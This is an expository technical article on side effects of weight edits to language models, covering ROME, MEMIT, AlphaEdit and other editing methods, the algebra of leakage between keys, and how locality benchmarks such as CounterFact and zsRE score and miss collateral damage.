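# Side effects of model editing: how to check that a weight edit changed only the intended behaviour

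## What is a weight edit, and what counts as a side effect?

A weight edit is a direct change to the parameters of a trained neural network, meant to alter one fact or behaviour and leave everything else as it was. Researchers call the field model editing or knowledge editing, and most of its methods are for language models. A persistent problem is side effects, which are changes in the model's behaviour that are not intended and do not follow from the intended change. For example, changing a model's answer about one museum may also change its answers about other museums or a president's birthplace.

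### Weights, layers, tokens and probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token, transforms it and passes the result to the next layer. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, a layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what each layer does. The models used in the early editing papers had from 110 million to more than 10 billion weights.

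The weights hold a fact only as a tendency to predict certain words, not as an entry that reads "Space Needle: Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) give the example of a GPT model that reliably predicts "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is located in the city of". Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) add in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* that each fact is spread over many weights, each of which affects many facts. This overlap is why an edit to one fact can have side effects.

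Zhu and colleagues call retraining on corrected data the natural and reliable approach, but say it is impractical for a handful of facts, because finding every passage that states the old fact is hard and training from scratch takes too much computation. A lookup table that overrides the model on known mistakes needs little computation, but *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) notes that it fails when someone rewords the question. Another option is fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on the new facts alone. When Zhu and colleagues tried this, the model learned the new facts well, but its accuracy on the other facts fell almost to zero. Editing methods try to avoid that loss while keeping computation as low as in fine-tuning.

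### The running example: the Louvre is in Rome

An edit request states what should change. For facts, researchers usually write it as a subject, a relation, an old object and a new object:

(Louvre, is in the city of, Paris) → (Louvre, is in the city of, Rome)

In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) edited GPT-2-medium, a small model with 355 million weights, to place the Louvre in Rome. They chose a false fact because the edit must be the cause if the model repeats it, whereas a true answer could have come from training. CounterFact, a standard test set, contains 21,919 false statements of this kind.

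In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) object that turning true answers into false ones shows little about how well a method repairs real errors. They cite earlier work in which planting a falsehood was easier than correcting a mistake.

### The families of editing methods

**Constrained fine-tuning** keeps the extra training but limits how far the weights may move. Zhu and colleagues minimise the error on the new facts subject to ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ δ, where θ₀ is the original weights, θ the new ones and δ the maximum distance allowed. If δ is very small, the model hardly learns the new facts, and if it is large, accuracy on the other facts collapses again. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) object that a tiny change in the weights can change the output on many inputs, so they limit the change in the outputs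 instead.

**Learned editors** are separate networks that compute the weight change. The best known is MEND, introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021). MEND takes the gradient, the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning would push each weight, and passes it through small networks that turn it into a more targeted change. The gradient for a layer of 10,000 by 10,000 weights is too big to process whole, so MEND splits it into two vectors and processes those. Training balances two aims, that the edited model gives the new answer to rewordings of the edited prompt and that its output on a randomly drawn other prompt does not change.

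**Locate-and-edit methods** first look for where the model recalls the fact. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's name until the model lost the answer, then restored its internal states one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, one important site was in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Their method, ROME, rewrites a single feed-forward matrix there. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. Newer methods in this family include *AlphaEdit* (2025), which adds a step meant to protect knowledge that should not change, and *DOW-KE* (2026), which optimises the weights of several layers directly.

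**Methods that leave the original weights unchanged** store the correction elsewhere. SERAC, introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), keeps edits in an external memory. A second, smaller model answers any question that a classifier matches to a stored edit, and the original model answers the rest. In-context editing puts the new fact into the prompt, often with worked examples. *Transformer-Patcher* (2023) is a borderline case because it adds one new neuron for each mistake but leaves the existing ones unchanged.

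An edit can have side effects even if it leaves the model's weights untouched. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that SERAC kept the original behaviour on 89.3% of questions about neighbouring subjects, but on only 33.1% of unrelated questions about the edited subject itself. The classifier probably relied too heavily on the subject's name. In the Louvre case, a question about the museum's architect could trigger the correction about Rome.

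Edits can also target behaviours. Mitchell and colleagues used SERAC to make a chat model's opinion of bananas negative with the request "Topic: bananas, sentiment: negative". *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also covers edits that erase private or harmful information. Such edits are harder to test than factual ones because they have no single right answer to check against.

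### Scope, reliability, generalisation and locality

Let f be the unedited model, f′ the edited one, and f(x) the answer that f gives to the prompt x. An edit request supplies a prompt xₑ and a desired answer yₑ, here "The Louvre is in the city of" and "Rome". The *scope* S is the set of prompts on which the edit is supposed to change the output. Three scores follow, each an average over many edits or prompts:

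- *Reliability*: how often f′(xₑ) = yₑ.
- *Generalisation*: how often f′(x) = yₑ when x is a rewording of xₑ.
- *Locality*: how often f′(x) = f(x) when x lies outside S. Some papers call this specificity.

A locality test compares the edited model with the unedited model, not with the truth. If the unedited model wrongly places the Prado in Barcelona, a perfectly local edit to an unrelated fact preserves that mistake.

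The requirements go back to Sinitsin and colleagues, who worked on image classification and machine translation and asked for reliability, locality and efficiency. One of their experiments shows that reliability does not guarantee locality. They took an image classifier with an error rate of 6.3% and made 1,000 separate edits, each forcing a random label onto one test image. Two standard update rules, RMSProp and Adam, both succeeded on every edit, but RMSProp changed the error rate on the whole test set by 1.77 percentage points on average, and Adam by 19.4.

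De Cao and colleagues applied the requirements to factual knowledge in language models and added that an edit should also hold when the fact is reworded. They also gave a practical reason for locality. People may have analysed and tested the predictions of a model in production at length, and an edit that disturbs those predictions undoes that work. Their terms can mislead a modern reader, because their "reliability" includes leaving other facts unchanged and their "generality" means that a method works on models with no special preparation. Mitchell and colleagues use reliability, generality and locality in their present senses in the MEND paper.

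Checking whether two answers match is a coarse test. Suppose that for "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" the unedited model gives Paris a probability of 0.8 and Rome 0.1, and the edited model gives Paris 0.5 and Rome 0.4, with all other tokens as before. Paris still wins, so the answers match, yet the edit has leaked. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence picks this up. It measures how far the edited model's distribution p′ over next tokens w differs from the original distribution p:

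KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(w) · log( p(w) / p′(w) ), summed over all tokens w

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.24 with natural logarithms. Identical distributions give 0. The MEND paper defines locality as a small average KL divergence on unrelated prompts.

Perplexity is a cruder test, which measures how well the model still predicts ordinary text. To compute it, a tester runs the model over a passage, averages −log p, where p is the probability the model gave each token that actually came next, and raises e to that average. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20; lower is better. The test needs no list of facts, and a sharp rise is a warning of general breakdown, but a single wrong fact, such as the wrong museum, will hardly change the score. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues,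 2024) describes work that uses perplexity to check for such breakdown after long runs of edits.

### Two ideals of a clean edit

People who call an edit "local" may mean that it changes nothing outside the edited prompt and its rewordings, which is the strict ideal, or that it changes nothing except what the new fact implies.

Both ideals appear in the literature, sometimes in the same paper. De Cao and colleagues first write that an answer should change only if one of the revised facts influences it, which is the second ideal. Their formal definition then asks for new weights that change one prediction "while keeping all other predictions unchanged", which is the first. The formal definition by Zhang and colleagues is also strict, requiring the original and edited models to agree on every piece of knowledge except the edited one. Mitchell and colleagues, in the SERAC paper, instead include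 logically entailed facts in the edit's scope. After an edit to the name of Britain's prime minister, for example, the answer to "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?" should also change.

After an edit that places the Louvre in Rome, the ideals disagree about how the model should answer "In which country is the Louvre?" The strict ideal requires the old answer, France, so it allows a model to place the museum in both Rome and France. Nobody correcting a fact would want that result. The strict ideal's appeal is probably convenience, since a tester needs only the old outputs and doesn't have to judge which other facts should change with the edit.

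In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use *ripple effect* to mean a change in another fact that the edit implies, and that therefore ought to happen. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses the same phrase for unwanted changes. Since those are already called side effects, it is worth keeping "ripple effect" for the wanted ones. A side effect can still be an improvement, as it would be if the Louvre edit happened to correct the model's mistake about the Prado. *Collateral damage* is the narrower term for side effects that make the model worse at something.

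The table applies the second ideal to the Louvre, assuming an unedited model that answers correctly.

| Question | Before the edit | After a sound edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| What city is home to the Louvre? | Paris | Rome | Rewording |
| In which country is the Louvre? | France | Italy | Rome is in Italy |
| In which city is the museum that holds the *Mona Lisa*? | Paris | Rome | The answer depends on the edited fact |
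| In which city is the Eiffel Tower? | Paris | Paris | A different subject |
| Who designed the Louvre's glass pyramid? | I. M. Pei | I. M. Pei | Another fact about the same subject |
| In which city is the Louvre Abu Dhabi? | Abu Dhabi | Abu Dhabi | A different museum with a similar name |
| Where was Barack Obama born? | Honolulu | Honolulu | No connection |
| Did French kings live in the Louvre? | Yes | Unclear | Depends on how the Louvre came to be in Rome |
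| Does the French state own the Louvre? | Yes | Unclear | The same |

Asking an edited model where Obama was born can reveal a side effect. When Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues mentioned the Louvre before the prompt "Obama was born in", their edited model completed it with "Rome".

The last two rows have no agreed answer, and wording the questions more carefully would not produce one. Hase and colleagues discuss a similar edit, "The Space Needle is in London", and point out that it comes with no source, evidence or surrounding conversation. Perhaps workers took the Louvre apart and rebuilt it in Rome last year, in which case French kings did live in it. Perhaps it has always stood in Rome, in which case much of French history has to change. Or perhaps the museum moved its collection and name into a Roman palace, in which case even the row about the glass pyramid is in doubt. Philosophers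 have proposed ways to decide which possible world is closest to the actual one, but for many cases these give no clear answer.

Realistic edits have the same problem. Hase and colleagues ask where the British prime minister would live if not at 10 Downing Street. Some implications are also only probabilistic. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change a model's estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much.

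Mitchell and colleagues accept that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous. They therefore specify the scope by example, with prompts whose answers should change and prompts whose answers should not, some written by hand and some generated automatically. Whoever builds the set decides the unclear cases or leaves them out, so two testers who decide differently about the French kings can examine the same edited model and disagree on whether it has a side effect.

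## Why does a small change to the weights reach unrelated answers?

A language model uses the same weight matrix to answer many questions, so editing the matrix to change a fact about the Louvre also changes the matrix's output for other subjects. For locate-and-edit methods, a short formula gives the size of that change.

### A layer as a memory

The feed-forward part of a transformer layer works in two steps. A first matrix and a non-linear function turn the current token's state into a long list of numbers, the *key* k. A second matrix W multiplies the key, and the model adds the result, the *value* Wk, to the token's state. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that links keys to values. When the model processes "The Louvre", the key at the last token of the name identifies the museum, and the value contains the information the model retrieves about it, including its location in Paris.

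Let the columns of a matrix K be the keys that the layer has learned, and the columns of V their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has found the W with the smallest total squared error, ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative of that error to zero gives

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

This is an idealisation, since training minimises the prediction error of the whole network. But the idealisation makes it possible to calculate the overlap between facts.

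### Deriving the ROME update

ROME edits one such matrix. Meng and colleagues first compute a key for the subject, k*. They run the model on the subject's name after each of 50 random snippets of text and average the keys at the name's last token.

Next, a gradient search looks for the new value, v*, without changing any weights. This is a vector that makes the model complete "The Louvre is in the city of" with "Rome" when it replaces the layer's normal output at that token. A penalty in the search keeps the model's predictions after "The Louvre is a" close to the original ones.

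Finally, W has to change so that it returns v* for k*. Many matrices would do that, and ROME picks the one that keeps the squared error on the old pairs as small as possible:

minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k* = v*

The solution takes five steps.

1. Introduce a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, one for each coordinate of the constraint, and form ½‖W′K − V‖² − Λᵀ(W′k* − v*).
2. Set the derivative with respect to W′ to zero. This gives W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ.
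3. Subtract the condition that the old matrix satisfied, WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Writing C for KKᵀ, what remains is (W′ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ.
4. Multiply by the inverse of C, which is symmetric: W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.
5. Put this into the constraint. Wk* + Λ(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*) = v*, so Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

C is the second-moment matrix of the keys. Its diagonal records how large each coordinate of the keys tends to be, and the other entries record which coordinates tend to rise and fall together. Nobody has the list of keys a model learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimate C by running the model on a sample of Wikipedia text. Keys that arise mostly in code or casual chat contribute little to this estimate, so ROME keeps disturbance low mainly for keys like those in Wikipedia.

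The added matrix Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ is a column times a row, so it has rank one. Although this is the simplest kind of change, it generally alters every entry of W a little.

### How much of an edit leaks

Now take any other key k, say the key for the Prado. The edit changes its value by

W′k − Wk = Λ(k*ᵀC⁻¹k) = (v* − Wk*) · (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The first factor, v* − Wk*, is the change intended for the Louvre. The second is a single number, the *leakage fraction*, which is 1 for the Louvre's own key and 0 for a key that the edit doesn't affect. When it is negative, the edit pushes the other key's value in the opposite direction. The edit adds a multiple of the same vector to every key's value, so an edit that moves the Louvre from Paris towards Rome also moves subjects with overlapping keys towards Rome.

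Two dimensions are enough to show what C does. Let k* = (1, 0) and k = (0.6, 0.8). If C is the identity matrix, the fraction is the plain overlap between the two keys:

(1 · 0.6 + 0 · 0.8) / 1 = 0.6

Now suppose that the two coordinates tend to rise together, so that C has ones on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. Then C⁻¹k* = (4/3, −2/3), and the fraction is

(4/3 · 0.6 − 2/3 · 0.8) / (4/3) = 0.2

In effect, the update now responds to the first coordinate minus half of the second. C gives less weight to the part of the overlap between k and k* that is common among keys in general.

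The discount also increases the change for some keys. The key (0, 1) has no overlap with k* and would receive nothing if C were the identity, but with the correlated C it receives −0.5 of the intended change. ROME uses this update because it minimises the sum of the squared fractions over all the keys used to compute C. That sum is 1 / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), which is 0.75 here, compared with 1 for an update that ignores the correlation. It is never zero, but it is small for a subject whose key points in a direction that few other keys share, so unusual subjects should be easier to edit cleanly than typical ones.

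The fraction of 0.6 also applies to an ordinary fine-tuning step on a single token. The gradient for W is again a column times the token's key, without C, so the step's effect on another key depends on the plain overlap between the two keys.

A leakage fraction describes the output of one layer. Whether an answer changes depends on what the later layers do with the disturbed value, and on how much more probable the old answer was than the alternatives. A fraction of 0.2 may leave every answer about the Prado unchanged, or it may change one that was only slightly more probable than the next.

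The formula does not protect other facts about the Louvre. A GPT-style model processes text from left to right, so its computation at the last token of "The Louvre" cannot depend on whether the rest of the prompt is about the city or the architect. Both prompts produce the same key at that token, so the fraction is 1, or very close to 1 because k* is an average over different openings. The other facts can survive only if v* still carries them. The penalty on "The Louvre is a" is meant to encourage this, but it covers only that short prompt and does not target any particular fact.

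### MEMIT: many facts and several layers

For MEMIT, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replace ROME's strict constraint with a compromise. Let K₁ hold the keys of all the new facts and R the changes wanted in their values. The update to a layer is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of text, multiplied by a weight λ. A typical λ is 15,000, and a larger one gives old knowledge more say against the new facts.

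For a single edit, the edited key receives a / (1 + a) of the intended change, where a = k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*, and every other key's share shrinks by the same factor. If C₀ is the identity in the two-dimensional example, a is 1, so k* receives 0.5 of the change and k receives 0.3, which is still a ratio of 0.6. Raising λ therefore reduces the leakage and the edit in the same proportion.

The second difference is that MEMIT spreads the change across several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8, which causal tracing had suggested act together in recalling facts.

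1. For each new fact, find the state that the subject's last token should have after layer 8 for the model to give the new answer.
2. Measure the gap between that state and the current one.
3. Change layer 3 so that it closes one sixth of the gap.
4. Run the model again, because the change to layer 3 alters the keys that reach the later layers.
5. Change layer 4 to close one fifth of what remains, then layer 5 to close a quarter, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest.

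If every layer meets its target, each contributes one sixth of the total change. The change is spread across layers because earlier work on constrained fine-tuning found that edits are more robust when the weights move less.

By the same algebra, an unrelated subject receives roughly the average of its leakage fractions in the six layers. Averaging reduces the leakage if the subject's key overlaps with the Louvre's in only one layer, but not if it overlaps in all six. The recalculation in step 4 covers only the facts in the batch. For everything else, a disturbance in layer 3 shifts the keys in layer 4, and no later step corrects for it.

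### AlphaEdit: keeping the edit away from sampled keys

ROME and MEMIT keep the disturbance of old keys small. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to make it zero. They stack the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and compute K₀K₀ᵀ. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a direction in the space of keys, and its eigenvalue is the total squared length of the sampled keys along that direction. If the eigenvalue is zero, no sampled key has a component in that direction.

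A projection matrix P keeps the unused directions and removes all others. AlphaEdit adds ΔP to the weights where another method would add Δ. Since PK₀ = 0,

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and every sampled key returns exactly the value that it did before. With these keys out of danger, Fang and colleagues drop the term that protects old knowledge from their objective. The update only has to fit the new facts, stay small and leave earlier edits alone.

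The guarantee covers only linear combinations of the sampled keys. If the only sampled key in the two-dimensional example is (0.6, 0.8), P keeps only the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6). For an edit at k* = (1, 0), the leakage to a key k, relative to the edited key, is k*ᵀPk / k*ᵀPk*. This is 0 for the sampled key, but −0.75 for the unsampled key (0, 1), even though that key is perpendicular to k*.

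A larger sample protects more keys but leaves fewer free directions. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that with real data K₀K₀ᵀ usually has no zero eigenvalues, so an exact guarantee would forbid every edit. Fang and colleagues avoid this by treating eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero, but the sampled keys have small components along those directions, so edits change their values too. Liu and colleagues measured the total change in these values during 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B. With Fang and colleagues' method, the change was above zero from the start and grew, and it was often larger than with MEMIT, which has no such guarantee.

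Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, found that the projection P removes almost nothing in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, because only a few dozen directions exceed the cut-off and P is therefore almost the identity matrix. Switching it off barely changed reliability, generalisation or locality in most of the settings they tried. The penalty on the size of the update mattered far more. When they lowered the cut-off so that P removed more directions, locality improved but the edits began to fail, presumably because the removed directions also carried information about the edited subjects.

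Both papers propose rival methods, so their authors have a reason to look for weaknesses in AlphaEdit. Still, the two findings are consistent. If P is close to the identity, AlphaEdit's leakage is close to the plain overlap between keys, which was 0.6 in the first example. MEMIT keeps the matrix C, which reduced the leakage to 0.2. This difference could explain why AlphaEdit often leaked more.

The equation covers only the values that one matrix returns for certain keys, which is narrower than the claim in Fang and colleagues' abstract that the edited model's output remains unchanged when someone asks about the preserved knowledge. A prompt has many tokens, each with its own key in each edited layer, and the answer is guaranteed to stay the same only if P protects all of those keys. Even a perfect projection would not have stopped the Louvre edit from changing the model's answer about Obama's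 birthplace in the experiment by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues. The edit changed the value at the token "Louvre" in the prompt, as intended. Attention could then carry that change forward to the words about Obama, whether or not their keys overlap with the Louvre's, so a guarantee for the whole network needs different tools.

### Which facts leak most

The formula predicts leakage between keys that overlap, and some overlap is unavoidable. An n-dimensional space has at most n directions at right angles to one another, so if a layer stores more than n facts, some of their keys must overlap, which is called *superposition*. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives mathematically that the extent of superposition determines how strongly edits interfere with other knowledge, and reports finding superposition in every language model examined. The measured overlaps centre on zero but have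 heavy tails, so most pairs of facts hardly interfere and a few interfere strongly. A tester who checks a handful of random facts is likely to miss the strong cases. The paper also finds that superposition follows a scaling law, and suggests trying edits on larger models with sparser architectures.

Nobody knows every fact a real model stores, so Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented facts in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*. They generated networks of facts with 200 entities and 50 relations, each with five interchangeable names. In one kind of network, any two entities were equally likely to be linked. The other kind had hubs, a few entities with very many links, just as a country appears in far more facts than a village does in real life. Each fact became a three-token sentence made up of a subject, a relation and an object.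 They trained GPT-2-style models with 6, 12 and 24 layers, which learned about 99% of the facts, and then edited facts one at a time with ROME.

The table shows how often the edited model still gave the original answer, for facts that share the edited fact's subject and for facts that share its relation. The last two columns give the average push, which is the length of the change in the edited layer's output. The push equals the leakage fraction times the size of the intended change, by the algebra above.

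| Network | Layers | Same subject: kept | Same relation: kept | Same subject: push | Same relation: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even links | 6 | 57% | 100.0% | 19.2 | 3.8 |
| Even links | 12 | 40% | 99.8% | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| Even links | 24 | 36% | 99.1% | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Hubs | 6 | 48% | 99.9% | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Hubs | 12 | 25% | 99.9% | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Hubs | 24 | 17% | 99.8% | 5.9 | 4.7 |

The edits badly damaged other facts about the same subject, as expected from their shared key. In the running example, moving the Louvre to Rome is much more likely to change the model's answer about who designed the Louvre's pyramid than its answer about where the Prado is. Takahashi and colleagues attribute this to the larger push on same-subject facts, but that can't be the whole explanation. In the deepest model with hubs, same-relation facts received about 80% as large a push as same-subject facts,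 yet nearly all the same-relation facts survived while five in six same-subject facts changed. The later layers must treat two pushes of similar length very differently, and the leakage fraction doesn't show how.

Takahashi and colleagues also asked which subjects are risky to edit. In the networks with hubs, editing a subject with more links tended to lose more accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match in order). This is probably partly because a subject with more links has more facts that can be harmed, if an edit mainly harms facts about its own subject. In the networks with even links, the correlations were only about 0.3. The paper describes this as no significant correlation, although it reports p-values well below 0.01. In most models, edits that moved the subject's internal state further also did more damage, but this relationship vanished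 in the deepest model with hubs.

In all six models, the facts about an edited subject that changed had relations more similar to the edited one, on average, than the facts that did not change. The answer to a question about the Louvre's country should therefore be more likely to change than the answer to one about its architect. The evidence on objects is weaker. The paper reports that answers with many close neighbours in the model's internal space were more likely to change, but most of the differences are tiny, and the difference is reversed in one of the six models.

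Another of their findings, that "distorted" facts are more vulnerable, is close to circular. They measure distortion as how far the edit moved the fact's final internal state, divided by how far it moved the subject's. Two facts about the same subject have the same divisor, so the finding is essentially that answers changed where the internal state changed more. A tester could not use distortion to predict damage before making the edit.

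All of these results come from one editing method and from models whose subjects are single tokens with no surrounding text. The contrast between same-subject and same-relation facts probably carries over to real models, because it is large and follows fairly directly from how ROME chooses its key, but the finer distinctions may not.

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) also uses synthetic knowledge, and the "shattering" in its title refers to damage to a model's internal representations. Facts about related entities can form an orderly arrangement in a model's internal space, and an edit that moves one entity may distort the arrangement for the rest. The edit could therefore also damage answers whose keys don't overlap with the edited one.

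The form of the edit request may also matter. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *"Why" Has the Least Side Effect on Model Editing*, used MEMIT to edit answers to news questions, grouped by question word, and tracked the models' average score on three sets of science questions. In LLaMA-2 7B, edits to "why" questions did the least harm, and "which" and "what" questions were the first to cause a second sharp drop. They suspect this is because the answer to a "why" question is a full sentence, which is closer to what the model learned to write than a bare name. GPT-2 XL showed no such pattern. The ranking is tentative because the study used only 80 questions of each type and no significance tests. It also concerns general ability, so a tester can't use it to predict which unrelated facts an edit will change.

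### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

Keys differ from layer to layer, so the leakage depends on which layer the editor changes. Locate-and-edit methods use causal tracing to choose the layer. Meng and colleagues supported this approach by applying ROME at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, where both generalisation and locality peaked in the middle layers. Generalisation was highest at layer 18, close to layer 15, where tracing had found the strongest effect. They concluded that their account of where and how the model stores facts was accurate.

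Peter Hase and colleagues tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found that where a fact is stored did not predict where editing works best. This conflicts less than it seems to with the result from Meng and colleagues, who had compared averages over many facts. Averages can agree even if the trace for a particular fact doesn't predict the best layer for editing it. They had also conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact equally well. If so, the layer where a model normally recalls that the Louvre is in Paris is not necessarily the best one to edit to change the answer to Rome.

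The finding also matters for AlphaEdit's guarantee, which assumes that the method has located the right key, as Suresh and Hariharan (2026) note in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. An editor who wants few side effects has more reason to try several layers and measure the damage from editing each one than to trust the trace.

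## How is locality scored, and how much do the standard scores miss?

A locality score depends on which questions a tester asks, how the model produces its answers, and what counts as a change. Many published scores come from two question sets, CounterFact and zsRE, and researchers have found faults in all three parts of the procedure.

### The two usual tests

CounterFact tests locality with prompts about nearby subjects that share the old answer. After the edit that moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome, a tester would ask which city the Eiffel Tower is in. One entry in the dataset changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English and has ten prompts about other French speakers, such as "The native language of Montesquieu is". These subjects are sensible to test because leakage towards Rome is visibly harmful where Paris is the right answer.

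zsRE is a question-answering set. Its edits come with rewordings made by translating the question into another language and back. For locality, testers borrow unrelated questions from Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. These have nothing to do with the edited subject, its relation or its old answer.

There are also two common ways to score the answers. Let p′ be the edited model's probabilities, o the old object and o* the new one.

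- *Old-versus-new score*: the share of test prompts x on which p′(o | x) > p′(o* | x). This is CounterFact's own measure, also known as the neighbourhood score.
- *Unchanged-answer score*: the share of test prompts on which the top answer stays the same, which is locality as already defined. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, use this definition.

The two can disagree in both directions. Suppose that the Louvre edit has these effects on two prompts about Paris:

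| Prompt | Model | Paris | Rome | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | Unedited | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| | Edited | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| The Musée Bourdelle is in the city of | Unedited | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| | Edited | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The edited model now puts the Eiffel Tower in London. This passes on the old-versus-new score, because the model still rates Paris as more likely than Rome, but fails on the unchanged-answer score. The edit did not change the model's answer for the Musée Bourdelle, a small museum in Paris, so this case passes on the unchanged-answer score. It fails on the old-versus-new score because of a mistake the model already made before the edit.

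An unedited model therefore scores below 100% on CounterFact, and its own score is the right baseline for judging an edit.

### Loud facts

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues use the term "loud facts" for associations like the one between Obama and Rome in their Louvre experiment. Mentioning the Louvre also made words related to Rome, such as "Vatican", more probable. The edit raised the model's highest raw token score too, so it apparently did more than replace "Paris" with "Rome" where intended.

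CounterFact misses both effects. None of the ten prompts about French speakers mentions Darrieux, so they don't trigger the edited value. A score that compares only the old and new answers also doesn't count "Vatican", which is neither.

To address the first problem, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues put a statement of the edited fact before every test prompt: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". They call the resulting set of prompts CounterFact+. For the second problem, they compute the KL divergence between the unedited and edited models' distributions over all possible next tokens. The table gives their 2023 results for single edits to GPT-J. The fine-tuning is constrained and applied to one layer.

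| Method | Old-versus-new, plain prompt | Old-versus-new, edit in front | KL (millionths), plain prompt | KL (millionths), edit in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 3.5 | 18 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 9.9 |

MEMIT appears almost harmless on plain prompts. When the edited statement is placed before the prompt, fine-tuning becomes the best of the three methods on both measures. GPT-2 XL showed the same reversal in the score that compares the old and new answers, where ROME fell from 0.76 to 0.14. Fine-tuning is still not the better method overall, since its edits carry over less well to reworded prompts.

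The unedited model's score also drops, from 0.83 to 0.63. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suspect recency bias, a model's tendency to repeat what it has just read, since the added sentence contains the new answer. The fairest comparison is therefore with the unedited model on the same prompts. By that measure, ROME lowers the score by 0.30, MEMIT by 0.23 and fine-tuning by 0.09, compared with 0.04, 0.01 and 0.04 on plain prompts. The side effects are real, but smaller than the raw scores suggest. CounterFact+ also cannot separate the effect of mentioning the subject from the effect of stating the new fact, and users will mention the subject far more often than they state the new fact.

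The KL figures are too small to be the sums that the paper's formula describes. When the edit statement was placed before the prompt, ROME lowered the old answer's average lead over the new one by 0.23 in probability. By Pinsker's inequality, a shift of that size requires an average divergence of at least 0.026, more than a thousand times the reported value. The published numbers are probably averages over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. If so, the ratios between them are still meaningful, but the values themselves are not comparable with KL values from other papers.

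### Different questions, different scores

Yao and colleagues ran both standard tests on GPT-J in 2023 and added three more. The first uses questions about other attributes of the edited subject. The second puts the edit before a neighbouring question, as CounterFact+ does. The third, run after 100 consecutive edits, checks an unrelated task, PIQA, in which the model picks the better of two answers to a question about everyday physics. All scores are percentages.

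| Method | zsRE: unrelated questions | CounterFact: neighbours | Neighbours, edit in front | Other facts about the subject | PIQA after 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 37.2 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 12.9 | 49.6 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 93.8 | 33.0 | 73.5 | 48.9 |
| ROME | 99.2 | 93.6 | 50.4 | 78.9 | 52.1 |
| MEMIT | 99.6 | 97.2 | 60.5 | 86.8 | 74.6 |
| SERAC | 99.9 | 98.9 | 39.2 | 99.5 | 74.8 |
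| Transformer-Patcher | 96.2 | 8.4 | 17.6 | 91.5 | 75.0 |
| In-context editing | 59.2 | 35.6 | 66.0 | 84.1 | 75.3 |

Transformer-Patcher kept 96% of answers on zsRE but only 8% on CounterFact, so a tester who used only zsRE would have called it safe. ROME and MEND, which score above 90% on both standard tests, scored about as well as guessing on PIQA after 100 edits. The PIQA column shows accumulated damage to a general ability, so it isn't comparable with the single-edit columns.

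For the middle column, Yao and colleagues give no score for the unedited model with the edit placed before the prompt, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from recency bias.

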